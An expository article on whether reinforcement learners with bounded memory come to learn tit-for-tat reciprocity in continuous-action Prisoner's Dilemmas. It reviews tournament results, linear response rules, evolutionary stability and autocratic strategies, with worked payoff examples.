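# Learning tit-for-tat with bounded memory in Prisoner's Dilemmas with continuous actions

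## The game, tit-for-tat and the learners

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base the next move on what the other did before. In tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Most research on tit-for-tat concerns a game with only two actions, cooperate and defect. Real exchanges usually allow something in between, since a supplier can deliver part of an order and a colleague can do half of the work. Game theory, evolutionary biology and machine learning share the question of whether a program that learns by trial and error, and remembers only a few past rounds, comes to reciprocate when cooperation is a matter of degree.

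### The dilemma and its repetition

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. If both keep silent, both get a mild sentence for lack of evidence, and if both confess, both get a harsher one. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the silent one gets the maximum sentence. Game theorists write R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator and S for the "sucker's payoff" that the cooperator then gets. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. For the repeated game, they usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

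The donation game is the simplest case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b, where b is greater than c. A player who defects gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Giving lowers a player's own payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, so a selfish player gives nothing in a single encounter.

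Repetition changes this, provided that the players do not know which round is the last. If they know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, because no retaliation can follow, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. The standard solution is a discount factor δ, the probability after each round that another one follows. The expected length of the game is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds. δ can also represent how much a player values the next round compared with the current one.

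*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains the effect by pairing tit-for-tat with a player who always defects. The defector exploits tit-for-tat in the opening round and then meets defection in every later round. In the donation game above, the defector earns 3 points in total, while two tit-for-tat players can each expect 2/(1 − δ), which is more for any δ above one third. But universal defection is also stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to give. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, as are infinitely many others, and which one a pair of players reaches depends on how they arrive at their strategies, which is why learning matters.

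### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through Axelrod's (1980) *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a "primer" on playing the repeated game, based on a computer tournament. Each of the fourteen programs, mostly written by experts in game theory, played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500.

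Tit-for-tat defects only in answer to a defection, so it can never finish a match ahead of its partner. It won the first tournament because entries were ranked by their total score over all matches, and it scored well with other cooperative entries. The eight entries that never defected first took the top eight places because they scored about 600 with one another. Tit-for-tat also won a second tournament, which had 63 entries. The entrants knew the result of the first tournament but not how long the matches would last. Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear".

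Later work suggests that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament format and the other entrants. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the first tournament's scores to replay it as a two-stage contest, with three groups of five and a final among the group winners. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the contests and the original runner-up won 30%. When they ranked the programs by matches won, tit-for-tat came last. Its win in the second tournament was more robust. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving program code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and a more elaborate variant of it won most of the others. They also found that the entrants were unusually cooperative,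 choosing to cooperate in 75% of all moves, partly because many had been designed with tit-for-tat in mind. Tit-for-tat does less well in noisier or more varied modern tournaments.

So tit-for-tat is a good strategy among players who are mostly willing to cooperate. Axelrod's results don't show whether a learner would find it, because its author entered it as a finished strategy.

### Cooperation by degrees

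Verhoeff (1992), in *The Trader's Dilemma*, described two traders who swap closed boxes, one supposedly full of rice and the other of beans. In the two-action game, a box is either full or empty. Verhoeff let the traders fill it partway, so each player chooses a number between 0 (total defection) and 1 (total cooperation), and interpolated linearly between the payoffs for the four outcomes of the two-action game. In the donation game, a player who gives x to a partner who gives y then earns b·y − c·x, or 3y − x with the numbers used here. If one gives 0.5 and the other 0.8, the first earns 1.9 and the second 0.7. The game is still a dilemma, because every extra 0.1 of cooperation lowers the giver's payoff in that round by 0.1, whatever the partner gives.

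Giving 0.7 in this game has the same expected payoff as cooperating with probability 0.7 in the two-action game, so many two-action results carry over. But the partner sees the 0.7 directly in this game, while in the two-action game they see only whether the player cooperated and need many rounds to estimate the probability.

*Autocratic Strategies for Iterated Games with Arbitrary Action Spaces* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) uses a continuous donation game in which cost and benefit may both be nonlinear, as long as neither ever falls and the benefit of any gift exceeds its cost. In one example, actions run from 0 to 2, the cost is twice the action, and the benefit levels off as the gift grows. Two players earn about 0.9 each if both give the maximum, but about 2.4 each if both give about 0.8. With curved payoffs, the most cooperative action can therefore be well above the level at which both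 players do best together, so a learner that settles at a middling level has not necessarily failed.

Graded actions also let players vary the size of a punishment, as Verhoeff pointed out, whereas in the two-action game they can vary only how long or how often they punish. Cheating can be subtler too, since a trader can hold back a few beans and expect nobody to notice. McAvoy and Hauert describe a strategy biologists call "raise-the-stakes", which starts with a small gift and gives more whenever the partner matches it. It does well when gifts come in fixed steps. When gifts can be any size, it evolves into defection, because a rival strategy can differ from it by an arbitrarily small amount and still behave quite differently. A strategy's success with a few fixed levels of action is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in the continuous game.

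### Response rules and memory

A player who reacts to the partner's last move needs only two instructions when there are two actions, but with graded actions the player needs a function that turns what the partner gave, any number from 0 to 1, into what the player gives next. André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, call this function a response rule. They call its slope responsiveness, which is how much the player's cooperation rises for each extra unit of the partner's. The simplest rules are straight lines, with a slope and an intercept (what the player gives to a partner who gave nothing). Graded tit-for-tat has intercept 0 and slope 1, and starts by giving 1.

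Generous tit-for-tat cooperates a little more than its partner last did. Verhoeff's version, "damped" tit-for-tat, moves part of the way from the partner's last action towards full cooperation. With a damping of one quarter, it answers 0.6 with 0.7 and 0 with 0.25, so its intercept is 0.25 and its slope is 0.75. This generosity is meant to keep mistakes from persisting. If two strict tit-for-tat players are cooperating fully and one slips to 0.6, the other answers with 0.6, the first copies that, and the shortfall of 0.4 passes back and forth for the rest of the game. Between two damped players, the shortfall shrinks to 0.3, then to 0.225, and so on towards zero.

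In the two-action game, the counterpart of a straight-line response rule is a pair of probabilities, p for cooperating after the partner cooperated and q for cooperating after the partner defected. Such a strategy is called reactive because it depends only on the partner's past moves. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call the difference p − q the degree of reciprocity. It is the slope of the response rule, since a player whose partner cooperates at rate y cooperates in the next round at an average rate of q + (p − q)y, where q is the intercept. If payoffs are also linear, two reactive players in the two-action game have the same expected earnings as the two corresponding straight-line responders in the graded game.

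An example in the textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* shows that two players with the same slope can earn different payoffs. One player has p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, and the other has p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, so both slopes are 0.6. In the long run, the first cooperates in 9 rounds out of 16 and the second in 7. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the more generous player earns 0.75 points a round and the other earns 1.25. This lasting imbalance comes entirely from the difference in their intercepts.

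The equivalence between the two games fails for curved payoffs, because a coin toss between 0 and 1 then has a different value from the level halfway between them. It also fails for many strategies that depend on the player's own last move. A memory-one strategy may use both players' moves in the last round. The famous example is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, which repeats the player's last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). The payoff is good exactly when the partner cooperated, so a Pavlov player repeats their own move after the partner cooperates and switches after the partner defects.

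| Strategy | After the partner cooperates | After the partner defects | Slope | A constant defector's long-run earnings per round (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | 3 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate one time in three | 2/3 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat own move | Switch own move | 1 after own cooperation, −1 after own defection | 1.5 |

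The memory window is the fixed number of recent rounds that a strategy can use. In the two-action game, even a short window allows an enormous number of strategies. García and van Veelen describe a simulation in which Axelrod let strategies use the last three rounds. There were 64 possible histories, plus 6 for the opening moves, which gave 2 to the power of 70 strategies. With graded actions, the number of possible histories is infinite after a single round. Even with only eleven levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), there are 121 possible outcomes for one round and almost 1.8 million for three. A learner cannot try them all, so it has to generalise from the histories it meets to the rest.

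### How the learners learn

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, called an agent, improves its behaviour through trial and error. In each round the agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Here the situation is whatever falls inside the memory window, and the reward is the round's payoff. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so response rules and strategies in Axelrod's sense are both policies. The agent aims to find a policy that maximises its total reward over the whole game, with later rewards weighted by the discount factor.

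Q-learning does this by keeping a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each round the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random.

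Suppose such an agent faces a partner with a fixed tit-for-tat strategy, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and both cooperated in the last round. Cooperating from here on is worth 20 points, defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 18.3, and defecting forever is worth 3. After a defection of its own, the agent still does better to cooperate at once (17 points) than to wait another round (15.3). The best policy is therefore to cooperate in every situation, so the agent has no reason to learn tit-for-tat itself.

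Policy-gradient methods don't use a table. The policy is a formula with adjustable numbers, for instance the intercept and slope of a response rule, and the agent adds some random variation to the formula's output. It then shifts the numbers so that actions which preceded higher rewards become more likely. This suits graded actions because the output can be any number between 0 and 1, whereas a Q-table needs a grid. However, the agent can learn about the slope only if its partner's behaviour varies. If the partner gives 1 in every round, a policy with intercept 1 and slope 0 takes the same actions as one with intercept 0 and slope 1, so the rewards can't be used to distinguish them.

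In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself or another learner of the same kind, so each agent is part of the other's environment. A Q-learner eventually finds the best policy if its environment is fixed, its window is suitable and it explores enough. This guarantee no longer holds when the other player is also learning, because the Q-learner's estimates describe a partner that has since changed. A naive learner ignores this and treats the other player as part of a fixed environment, so what it learns depends on which partner it is facing at the time. Wolfe and Plotkin study an idealised version, gradient learners that adjust their strategy in exactly the direction that would raise their payoff fastest. Such a learner becomes more cooperative while its partners reciprocate strongly and less cooperative while they reciprocate weakly, and its partners are changing in the same way.

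### Three tests for a learned tit-for-tat

Two trained agents that cooperate with each other may have learned nothing about reciprocity, as the example with the fixed partner shows. To test whether an agent reciprocates, an experimenter has to vary its partner's behaviour, including in ways that never came up in training, and look at three things.

An agent passes the response test if its action rises with the partner's. A constant policy fails, even if it always cooperates fully. Win-stay, lose-shift passes when the agent last cooperated but fails when it last defected, so the experimenter must also vary the agent's own last action.

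The slope test checks whether an agent's slope is steep enough for its partner to gain by cooperating. If the slope is 0.2, a partner who gives one more unit loses 1, gets back 0.2 units worth 3 each, and ends up 0.4 worse off. With a slope of 0.5, the partner gets back 1.5 for the same unit. The break-even slope is c/b, here one third, and somewhat higher if the partner discounts the future. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners also change direction at c/b when they face a single partner, so a learning partner has reason to cooperate with an agent whose slope is above this value and learns to defect against one whose slope is below it.

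The defector test measures how many points a player who never gives can take from the agent. Against tit-for-tat, that player gains 3 points in the first round and nothing after that. An agent with intercept 0.5 and slope 0.5 passes the other two tests, but it lets a constant defector gain 1.5 points in every round and loses 0.5 itself. A partner who adjusts would still prefer full cooperation, which earns 2 points a round, but a constant defector will keep collecting 1.5 for as long as the game lasts.

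## Mathematical analysis: which response rules sustain graded cooperation

When payoffs and response rules are both linear, simple algebra is enough to work out how much two players end up giving and whether either would gain by giving more. It is much harder to work out which rules last in a population where new variants keep appearing, and the published analyses disagree on the answer.

### Where two linear rules settle

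Suppose that one player gives x, the other gives y, and each answers the other's last action with a linear rule. Once play has settled, both rules hold at the same time:

x = q₁ + k₁y  and  y = q₂ + k₂x

Here q is a rule's intercept and k is its slope. Substituting for y gives

x = (q₁ + k₁q₂) / (1 − k₁k₂)

and swapping the subscripts gives y. Play approaches this steady state whenever k₁k₂ lies between −1 and 1, because any departure from it shrinks by the factor k₁k₂ every two rounds.

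Two players using a steep rule, 0.1 + 0.8x, where x is the partner's last action, settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Two players using a flat rule, 0.4 + 0.2x, settle at 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A steep player and a flat player also settle there, since both rules give 0.5 when x = 0.5. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player then earns 1 point a round. An observer who saw only the settled play couldn't tell the rules apart.

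The two rules differ in how long the opening moves affect play. If both players open with 1, two players using the steep rule go on to give 0.9, 0.82 and 0.76, while two using the flat rule give 0.6 and then 0.52. Under graded tit-for-tat, which has slope 1 and intercept 0, the effect never fades, so two players who both open with 0.3 give 0.3 for the rest of the game.

### When giving more pays

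The long-run payoff per round of the player who gives x is by − cx. The partner's rule makes y equal to q₂ + k₂x, so this payoff is

b·q₂ + (b·k₂ − c)·x

The factor b·k₂ − c is positive only if the partner's slope k₂ exceeds the break-even value c/b. This holds for any strategy the player uses, however long its memory, because over a long game the partner's average action is q₂ plus k₂ times the player's average action, regardless of the order of the player's gifts.

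| A player who always gives | earns against 0.1 + 0.8x | earns against 0.4 + 0.2x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.80 |

Only the steep rule gives a partner reason to move up from 0.5. Because the payoff is linear in x, the partner's best reply is to give everything if the rule's slope is above c/b and nothing if it is below. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) contains the same result for reactive strategies in the two-action game. At a slope of exactly c/b, the partner's payoff is the same at every level of giving, so there is no single best reply.

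A steep partner, like the Q-learner's tit-for-tat partner, gives a player a reason to cooperate but no reason to reciprocate. This causes much of the difficulty in the evolutionary analyses below.

Discounting raises the threshold because the partner responds one round later. A unit given now returns a discounted benefit of only δ·b·k₂, so the slope must exceed c/(δb). With δ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.37. If δ is below c/b, even tit-for-tat's slope of 1 is too low to meet the threshold.

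### From probabilities to graded actions

The same algebra applies to reactive strategies in the two-action game, with p − q as the slope and q as the intercept, so the probabilities of cooperating settle at the same values as the graded actions. Substituting those values into by − cx gives Wolfe and Plotkin's formula for the long-run payoff of two reactive strategies.

The two games match only on average, though. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players open at 0.6. In the graded game, both give 0.6 in every round. In the two-action game, each cooperates in the first round with probability 0.6, and that round determines the rest of the game. Both players cooperate forever with probability 0.36, both defect forever with probability 0.16, and otherwise they take turns defecting. Cooperation across these outcomes still averages 0.6.

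With discounting, early rounds count for more, so the steady state no longer determines the payoffs. The two games then give the same payoffs only if the probability of cooperating in the first round equals the first-round level of cooperation in the graded game.

The equivalence fails when payoffs are curved. In McAvoy and Hauert's example, where the benefit levels off, two players who both give 1 out of 2 earn about 2.3 each. Two players who each choose 0 or 2 by coin toss give the same amount on average but earn only about 0.5 each, because the second half of a large gift costs the giver as much as the first but benefits the recipient far less.

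*Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (McAvoy and Nowak, 2019) studies a player who remembers the probability with which it last cooperated, instead of the move that resulted, and adjusts this probability after seeing the partner's move. Every memory-one strategy, which responds to both players' last moves, has a linear counterpart of this kind. McAvoy and Nowak proved that any pair of payoffs a partner can bring about against the counterpart is also possible against the original, but the reverse is not always true.

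Reading probabilities as amounts is not enough to extend a two-action result about win-stay, lose-shift to graded actions. The rule's graded counterpart keeps its probability of cooperating, σ, when the partner cooperates and changes it to 1 − σ when the partner defects. If σ starts at 0.5, it stays there, and the partner can never bring about full cooperation. Against ordinary win-stay, lose-shift, however, the partner can bring about full cooperation by defecting once while the other player is defecting, and then cooperating.

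### Opening offers and generosity

In *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, a pair of papers on linear response rules, Wahl and Nowak (1999) treated the opening offer as part of the strategy. In the second paper, which adds errors to the game, the cooperative strategies that resisted defectors were optimistic (they opened with a high offer), generous (they always offered more than the partner had just given), and uncompromising (they offered full cooperation only to a partner who did the same).

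A straight-line rule that is both generous and uncompromising has only one free parameter, its slope k. A generous rule must stay above the partner's level whenever that level is below 1, and an uncompromising rule must not reach 1 before the partner does. The line must therefore pass through the point where both give 1, so its intercept is 1 − k. This is graded generous tit-for-tat, which Verhoeff called "damped".

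A steeper slope gives a constant defector less but slows recovery from a bad start. The defector collects 3(1 − k) points a round, which is 0.75 at a slope of 0.75 and 1.8 at a slope of 0.4. If two players with slope 0.75 open at 0.2, they climb back towards full cooperation, but each gives 3.2 fewer units in total than if they had opened at 1, and so loses 6.4 points. At slope 0.4, each loses 2.7 points. Two strict tit-for-tat players stay at 0.2 forever, so an optimistic opening matters most to the strictest reciprocators.

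Le and Boyd, in *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, agree that generosity helps but explain it differently. In their model, which has a limited set of strategies, a generous strategy earns the highest possible payoff against its own kind because, they argue, it raises contributions to the most efficient level. Errors did not affect their results, so they do not see generosity mainly as a remedy for mistakes. The example of players who open at 0.2 fits this account because none of them makes an error.

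Le and Boyd are also more pessimistic about cooperation. The generous strategy is stable in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but uncooperative strategies can always invade at the equilibrium itself, so cooperation is liable to break down eventually. Cooperation is also harder to establish and defend when the cost is convex, meaning that each further unit of help costs more than the last.

### The evolutionary case for slope 1

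A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare variants can't spread once nearly everyone in a population uses it. André and Day looked for such strategies among response rules, allowing costs and benefits to be nonlinear. Here b is the marginal benefit to the partner of one more unit of cooperation, and c is the marginal cost to the giver, both measured at the current level of cooperation. They assume that games last long enough that only the levels players settle at affect the payoffs.

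Suppose that the residents of a population have settled at some level, with slope k there. A rare mutant gives slightly more, by an amount d, whenever it meets a resident. The resident answers with kd more, so the mutant's payoff changes by (kb − c)d. If kb is larger than c, mutants that give a little more do better than the residents. If it is smaller, mutants that give a little less do better. The residents can be stable only if

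kb − c = 0

This is the c/b threshold again, but now as an equality. More than one strategy can satisfy it, because each level of cooperation can be stable with its own slope. In André and Day's simulations, giving u brings the partner 2u and costs u², so the marginal benefit is 2, the marginal cost is 2u, and stability requires the slope to equal u. Giving 0.5 therefore requires a slope of 0.5, and giving 1, which maximizes the two players' combined payoff, requires a slope of 1.

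André and Day's argument for slope 1 depends on what mutants earn when they meet each other. For example, suppose residents with slope 0.5 give 0.5 and earn 0.75 each. A mutant with slope 0.9 gives 0.51 to a resident, who answers with 0.505, so the mutant earns about 0.0001 points less than residents earn with each other. But two such mutants raise each other's giving to 0.555 and earn 0.80 each, so mutants do better than residents once they make up about 0.3% of the population. Mutants that deviate less need an even smaller share, so however small the share, some mutant gains.

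This route is closed only when the residents' slope is 1. The stability condition then requires b = c at the margin, so the pair's joint payoff is at its maximum. André and Day call this perfect reciprocity and found that it is also the only stable outcome in finite populations.

Copying alone doesn't bring players to the best level, so the full strategy, the "mirror rule", must also start at that level. Mirror players match any partner's level in the long run, so they do as well as that partner, and they earn the maximum when they meet each other. If games are long enough, they therefore spread from any starting share of the population.

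### Rules that respond to payoffs

Killingback and Doebeli (2002) proposed players who look at what they earned in the last round instead of at what the partner gave. In the linear version, a player gives m units more for each extra point earned. This rule also has an effective slope. If the partner permanently gives one more unit, the player earns b more, minus the cost of the player's own extra giving, so the slope satisfies k = m(b − ck), or

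k = mb / (1 + mc)

This slope exceeds c/b when m exceeds c/(b² − c²), which is one eighth for b = 3 and c = 1. Killingback and Doebeli had derived this threshold as the condition for some cooperation to evolve, and André and Day show that their analysis reproduces it.

At the level of cooperation that is best for the pair, where b = c, the effective slope is mb/(1 + mb), which is below 1 for every m. A payoff-based rule can therefore never satisfy both of André and Day's conditions, and some mutant can always invade it. Killingback and Doebeli's simulations suggest that a mixture of strategies persists instead. André and Day accept that this is possible, but argue that the simulations can't show whether the mixture is stable or changing very slowly.

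They also deny that these rules are the graded version of win-stay, lose-shift. They argue that win-stay, lose-shift depends on the player keeping or changing its last move, whereas a payoff-based player chooses a new level from scratch in every round.

### Gradual adjustment

André and Day also allowed a player to take its own last action into account. The simplest stable rules in this larger family are "adjustment rules":

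next action = own last action + g × (partner's last action − own last action)

Here g is greater than 0 and at most 1. With g = 1 the player copies the partner, as in tit-for-tat. With g = 0.2 the player closes a fifth of the gap in each round. If the partner stays at a new level, the player eventually reaches it, so the long-run slope is 1 for every g.

If the partner raises its action by one unit for a single round, this player returns the whole unit over time: 0.2 in the next round, then 0.16, then 0.128 and so on. An experimenter who looked only at the next response would measure a slope of 0.2, below the threshold of one third, and might wrongly conclude that cooperating with this player isn't worthwhile. To measure the slope of an agent that uses its own past actions, the experimenter has to hold the partner's level steady for many rounds.

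Slow adjustment makes a player easier to exploit. Starting from full cooperation, a player with g = 0.2 gives a constant defector a total of 5 units, worth 15 points, while a tit-for-tat player gives 1 unit, worth 3 points. But slow adjustment also reduces the damage from a single misread action. If a player misreads a gift as 0.4 too small, average cooperation falls by 0.2 between two tit-for-tat players but by only 0.04 between two players with g = 0.2.

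### Where the analyses part ways

All of these results are compatible with the c/b threshold, but they differ on whether evolution favours a slope of exactly 1 and whether cooperation then lasts. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how new strategies arise, how payoffs curve and how long games last.

In the simulations of Wahl and Nowak, perfect reciprocity didn't generally take over, although cooperative rules with slopes close to 1 were prominent. André and Day think this is because perfect reciprocity almost never appeared. When slope and intercept mutate randomly, the chance of getting exactly slope 1 and intercept 0 is practically zero, and rules close to these values can fail badly. A rule with slope 0.99 and intercept 0.005 settles at 0.5 against itself, and raising the intercept by only 0.001 moves that level to 0.6.

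André and Day got around the problem by inserting perfect reciprocity themselves, as 1% of all mutations. In the two runs they plot, the population started from a slope of −1 and ended at 1. They justify the insertion by arguing that copying is biologically simple and should arise more often than an arbitrary line. That may be true of animals, but it doesn't follow for a learner that adjusts a slope and an intercept in small steps. Their simulations are evidence that perfect reciprocity spreads once it is present, but they don't show whether it would arise without being inserted.

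In Le and Boyd's simulations, too, the outcome depended on how much mutants differed from their parents, ranging from a stable cooperative mixture to the complete collapse of cooperation.

The shape of the payoffs is just as important. André and Day's argument works only if the best level of cooperation lies between the minimum and maximum actions. In the linear donation game, more cooperation is always better for the pair, so cooperation rises to the maximum of 1. A mutant there can only give less, and if the residents' slope is above c/b, it loses a clear amount in every meeting with a resident. Rare mutants of this kind therefore can't invade at any slope above c/b, and a slope of 1 has no special advantage.

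But nothing in such a population keeps the response slope steep, because everyone gives 1 and nobody gives less to test the response. Players with flatter rules earn as much as the rest, and once enough of them have accumulated, defectors can profit. André and Day saw a related cycle when they let many strategies coexist, with perfect reciprocity persisting only as part of a mixture. Equivalent strategies spread alongside it and allowed defectors to spread, whose presence then favoured perfect reciprocity again.

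Finally, the mirror rule can spread from any initial share only if the analysis ignores the opening rounds. In the linear donation game, a mirror player who meets a constant defector loses 1 point in the first round. If mirror players make up 1% of a population of defectors, they do better than the defectors only when games last more than 51 rounds. André and Day regard the assumption of long games as their most serious restriction.

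### Autocratic strategies

McAvoy and Hauert study what a single player can enforce against any partner, without modeling a population or evolution. An autocratic strategy fixes a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. In two-action games, such strategies are called zero-determinant strategies.

With linear payoffs, every linear response rule already does this. The player's average action is a straight-line function of the partner's, so both payoffs are too, and each is therefore a straight-line function of the other. For b = 3 and c = 1, McAvoy and Hauert's formulas give the following rules when there is no discounting:

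| Type | Response to a partner who gives x | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | x | Both players earn the same |
| Extortionate | 5x/7 | The player earns twice as much as the partner |
| Generous | 2/7 + 5x/7 | The player falls short of 2 points by twice as much as the partner |
| Equaliser | 1/3 + x/3 | The partner earns 1 point |

The fair rule is tit-for-tat, and the generous one is graded generous tit-for-tat. The equaliser's slope is exactly c/b, so its partner cannot change its own payoff. The extortionate rule has the same slope as the generous one, so a partner who maximises its own payoff cooperates fully against either. Against the extortioner, that partner earns 1.14 points a round and the extortioner earns 2.29. Two extortioners who play each other end up with zero. A slope above c/b is therefore enough to make such a partner cooperate, but the intercept determines who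 benefits.

More surprisingly, McAvoy and Hauert show that a player can enforce such relations using only two levels, zero and the maximum, while the partner uses the whole range. The player turns the partner's last action into a probability of giving the maximum. With linear payoffs, this probability equals the response in the table. With curved payoffs, it depends on the shape of the curves, so the player needs a response to every level the partner might choose, not only to zero and the maximum.

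In their example, where benefits level off and the maximum gift is 2, a fair two-level player answers a gift of 0.8 with the maximum about 63% of the time. If the partner keeps giving 0.8, both earn about 1.5 points a round, whereas they would earn 2.4 each if the player copied the 0.8. Restricting a player to two levels preserves its control over relative payoffs but loses much of the total payoff. A learning agent that only chose extreme actions could therefore reciprocate fairly and still do poorly in a game with curved payoffs.

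Discounting limits this control. In the linear game, the extortioner can earn twice as much as the partner only if the chance of another round is at least 5/7. With any discounting, a player cannot enforce exactly equal payoffs, because tit-for-tat never recovers what it loses to a defector in the first round. McAvoy and Hauert also plotted their strategies' payoffs against 1,000 randomly chosen memory-one opponents at a continuation probability of 0.95, and the payoffs fell on the predicted lines.

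Generous strategies are also less attractive in the graded game. Two generous players are in equilibrium in the two-action game, but in the curved example they both end up giving the maximum and earn 0.9 each, and either could raise both payoffs by giving less. No generous autocratic strategy can target the 2.4 points available at the middling level, because that payoff is outside the range such strategies can enforce.

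## Mathematical analysis: what limits on the response do to stability

Cooperation ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full), so a response rule must produce values in that range. A linear rule does this without truncation only if its responses to full defection and full cooperation both lie between 0 and 1, so its slope cannot exceed 1.

A steeper rule would produce values below 0 or above 1, so it has to flatten somewhere. The simplest method is clipping, in which the player gives 0 when the formula falls below 0 and 1 when it rises above 1. Neural networks often use an S-shaped curve instead, which approaches 0 and 1 gradually. In both cases the response saturates, meaning that beyond some point the player reacts little or not at all to further changes in the partner's giving.

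In the two-action game, a player who looks back one round responds to only two possible moves, so the slope p − q never exceeds 1. With one-round memory, the effects of steeper slopes therefore appear only when actions are graded, but averaging over several rounds can produce them in the two-action game too.

### Two stable ends and a dividing point

If two players both use the rule 1.5x − 0.25, clipped at 0 and 1, and open at 0.6, they then give 0.65, 0.725, 0.8375 and 1. If they open at 0.4, they then give 0.35, 0.275, 0.1625 and 0. Each round multiplies their distance from 0.5 by 1.5 until they reach a limit. Two players who open at exactly 0.5 stay there, but the slightest error sends them up or down.

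With a slope below 1, the distance shrinks instead, so two players using the earlier rule 0.1 + 0.8x approach 0.5, their only stable point, from every opening. The steep pair has two stable points, full cooperation and full defection, separated by 0.5.

When the players use different rules, the product of the two slopes determines whether play is stable. A player using the clipped rule settles at 0.5 with a partner who uses 0.2 + 0.6x, because the product is 0.9, which is below 1. In André and Day's simulations, slopes ranged from −2 to 2, so some pairs had products above 1 or below −1. If the product was above 1, they had play end at one of the two limits, and the probability of each limit depended on how many opening offers led to it. If the product was below −1, the players' giving cycled without end, and André and Day assigned both players a payoff of zero.

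When both players move at the same time, they can also end up taking turns, one giving everything while the other gives nothing. Suppose one player opens at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, and both use the clipped rule. The 0.6 starts a chain of responses that climbs to 1, and the 0.4 starts another that falls to 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player then averages 1 point a round, instead of the 2 points from full cooperation.

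Steep rules also make it hard to learn a good opening offer. If both players open at 0.3, they end at 0, and a player who tries 0.35 instead still earns nothing in the long run. Players who try only small changes like this can't discover that opening above 0.5 would earn more.

### The margin at the top

The clipped rule reaches 1 when the partner gives five sixths, or about 0.83. Anything the partner gives beyond that brings nothing in return.

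| Partner gives | Partner receives | Partner earns | Player with the clipped rule earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 2.17 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The partner does best by giving 0.83 in every round, which earns 2.17 points instead of 2. The other player loses half a point. The slope is 1.5 on the sloping part of the rule, far above the break-even value c/b, but it is 0 on the flat part, where the partner saves 1 point for every unit held back.

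A learning partner that starts at full cooperation will therefore drift down to 0.83 and stop there, since giving any less would lower its payoff. How close it gets to 0.83 depends on the actions available. It keeps giving 1 if it can choose only 0 or 1, but settles on 0.9 and earns 2.1 if it can choose in steps of 0.1. The response is also flat at the bottom, where a partner that gives less than one sixth receives nothing. A learner that starts there drifts down to 0, even though it would earn far more at 0.83.

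If both players learn, cooperation can decline further. Suppose both start with the clipped rule and take turns lowering the maximum they will give, each stopping at the point where the other would start to give less. The first lowers its maximum to 0.83. The other then needs to give only 0.72 to keep receiving 0.83, and once it lowers its maximum to 0.72, the first can go down to 0.65. Each step raises the payoff of the player who takes it, but the maximums approach 0.5, where each player earns 1 point instead of 2. Any error that takes them below 0.5 can start a decline to 0. The clipped rule itself does not prevent this, though learners that could also change their slopes and intercepts might behave differently.

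The size of the margin follows from the slope k and the dividing point u:

margin = (1 − u)(1 − 1/k)

For k = 1.5 and u = 0.5, the margin is 0.5 × 1/3, or one sixth. A player can remove the margin by moving the dividing point up to 1, as in the rule 1.5x − 0.5, but then any shortfall from full cooperation grows until both players give nothing. With a slope above 1, a rule can recover from small shortfalls only if it leaves some margin. A slope close to 1 makes the margin small but also slows the recovery. This gives a further reason for Wahl and Nowak's finding that successful cooperators are uncompromising, because a player who gives 1 only to a partner who gives 1 leaves no margin.

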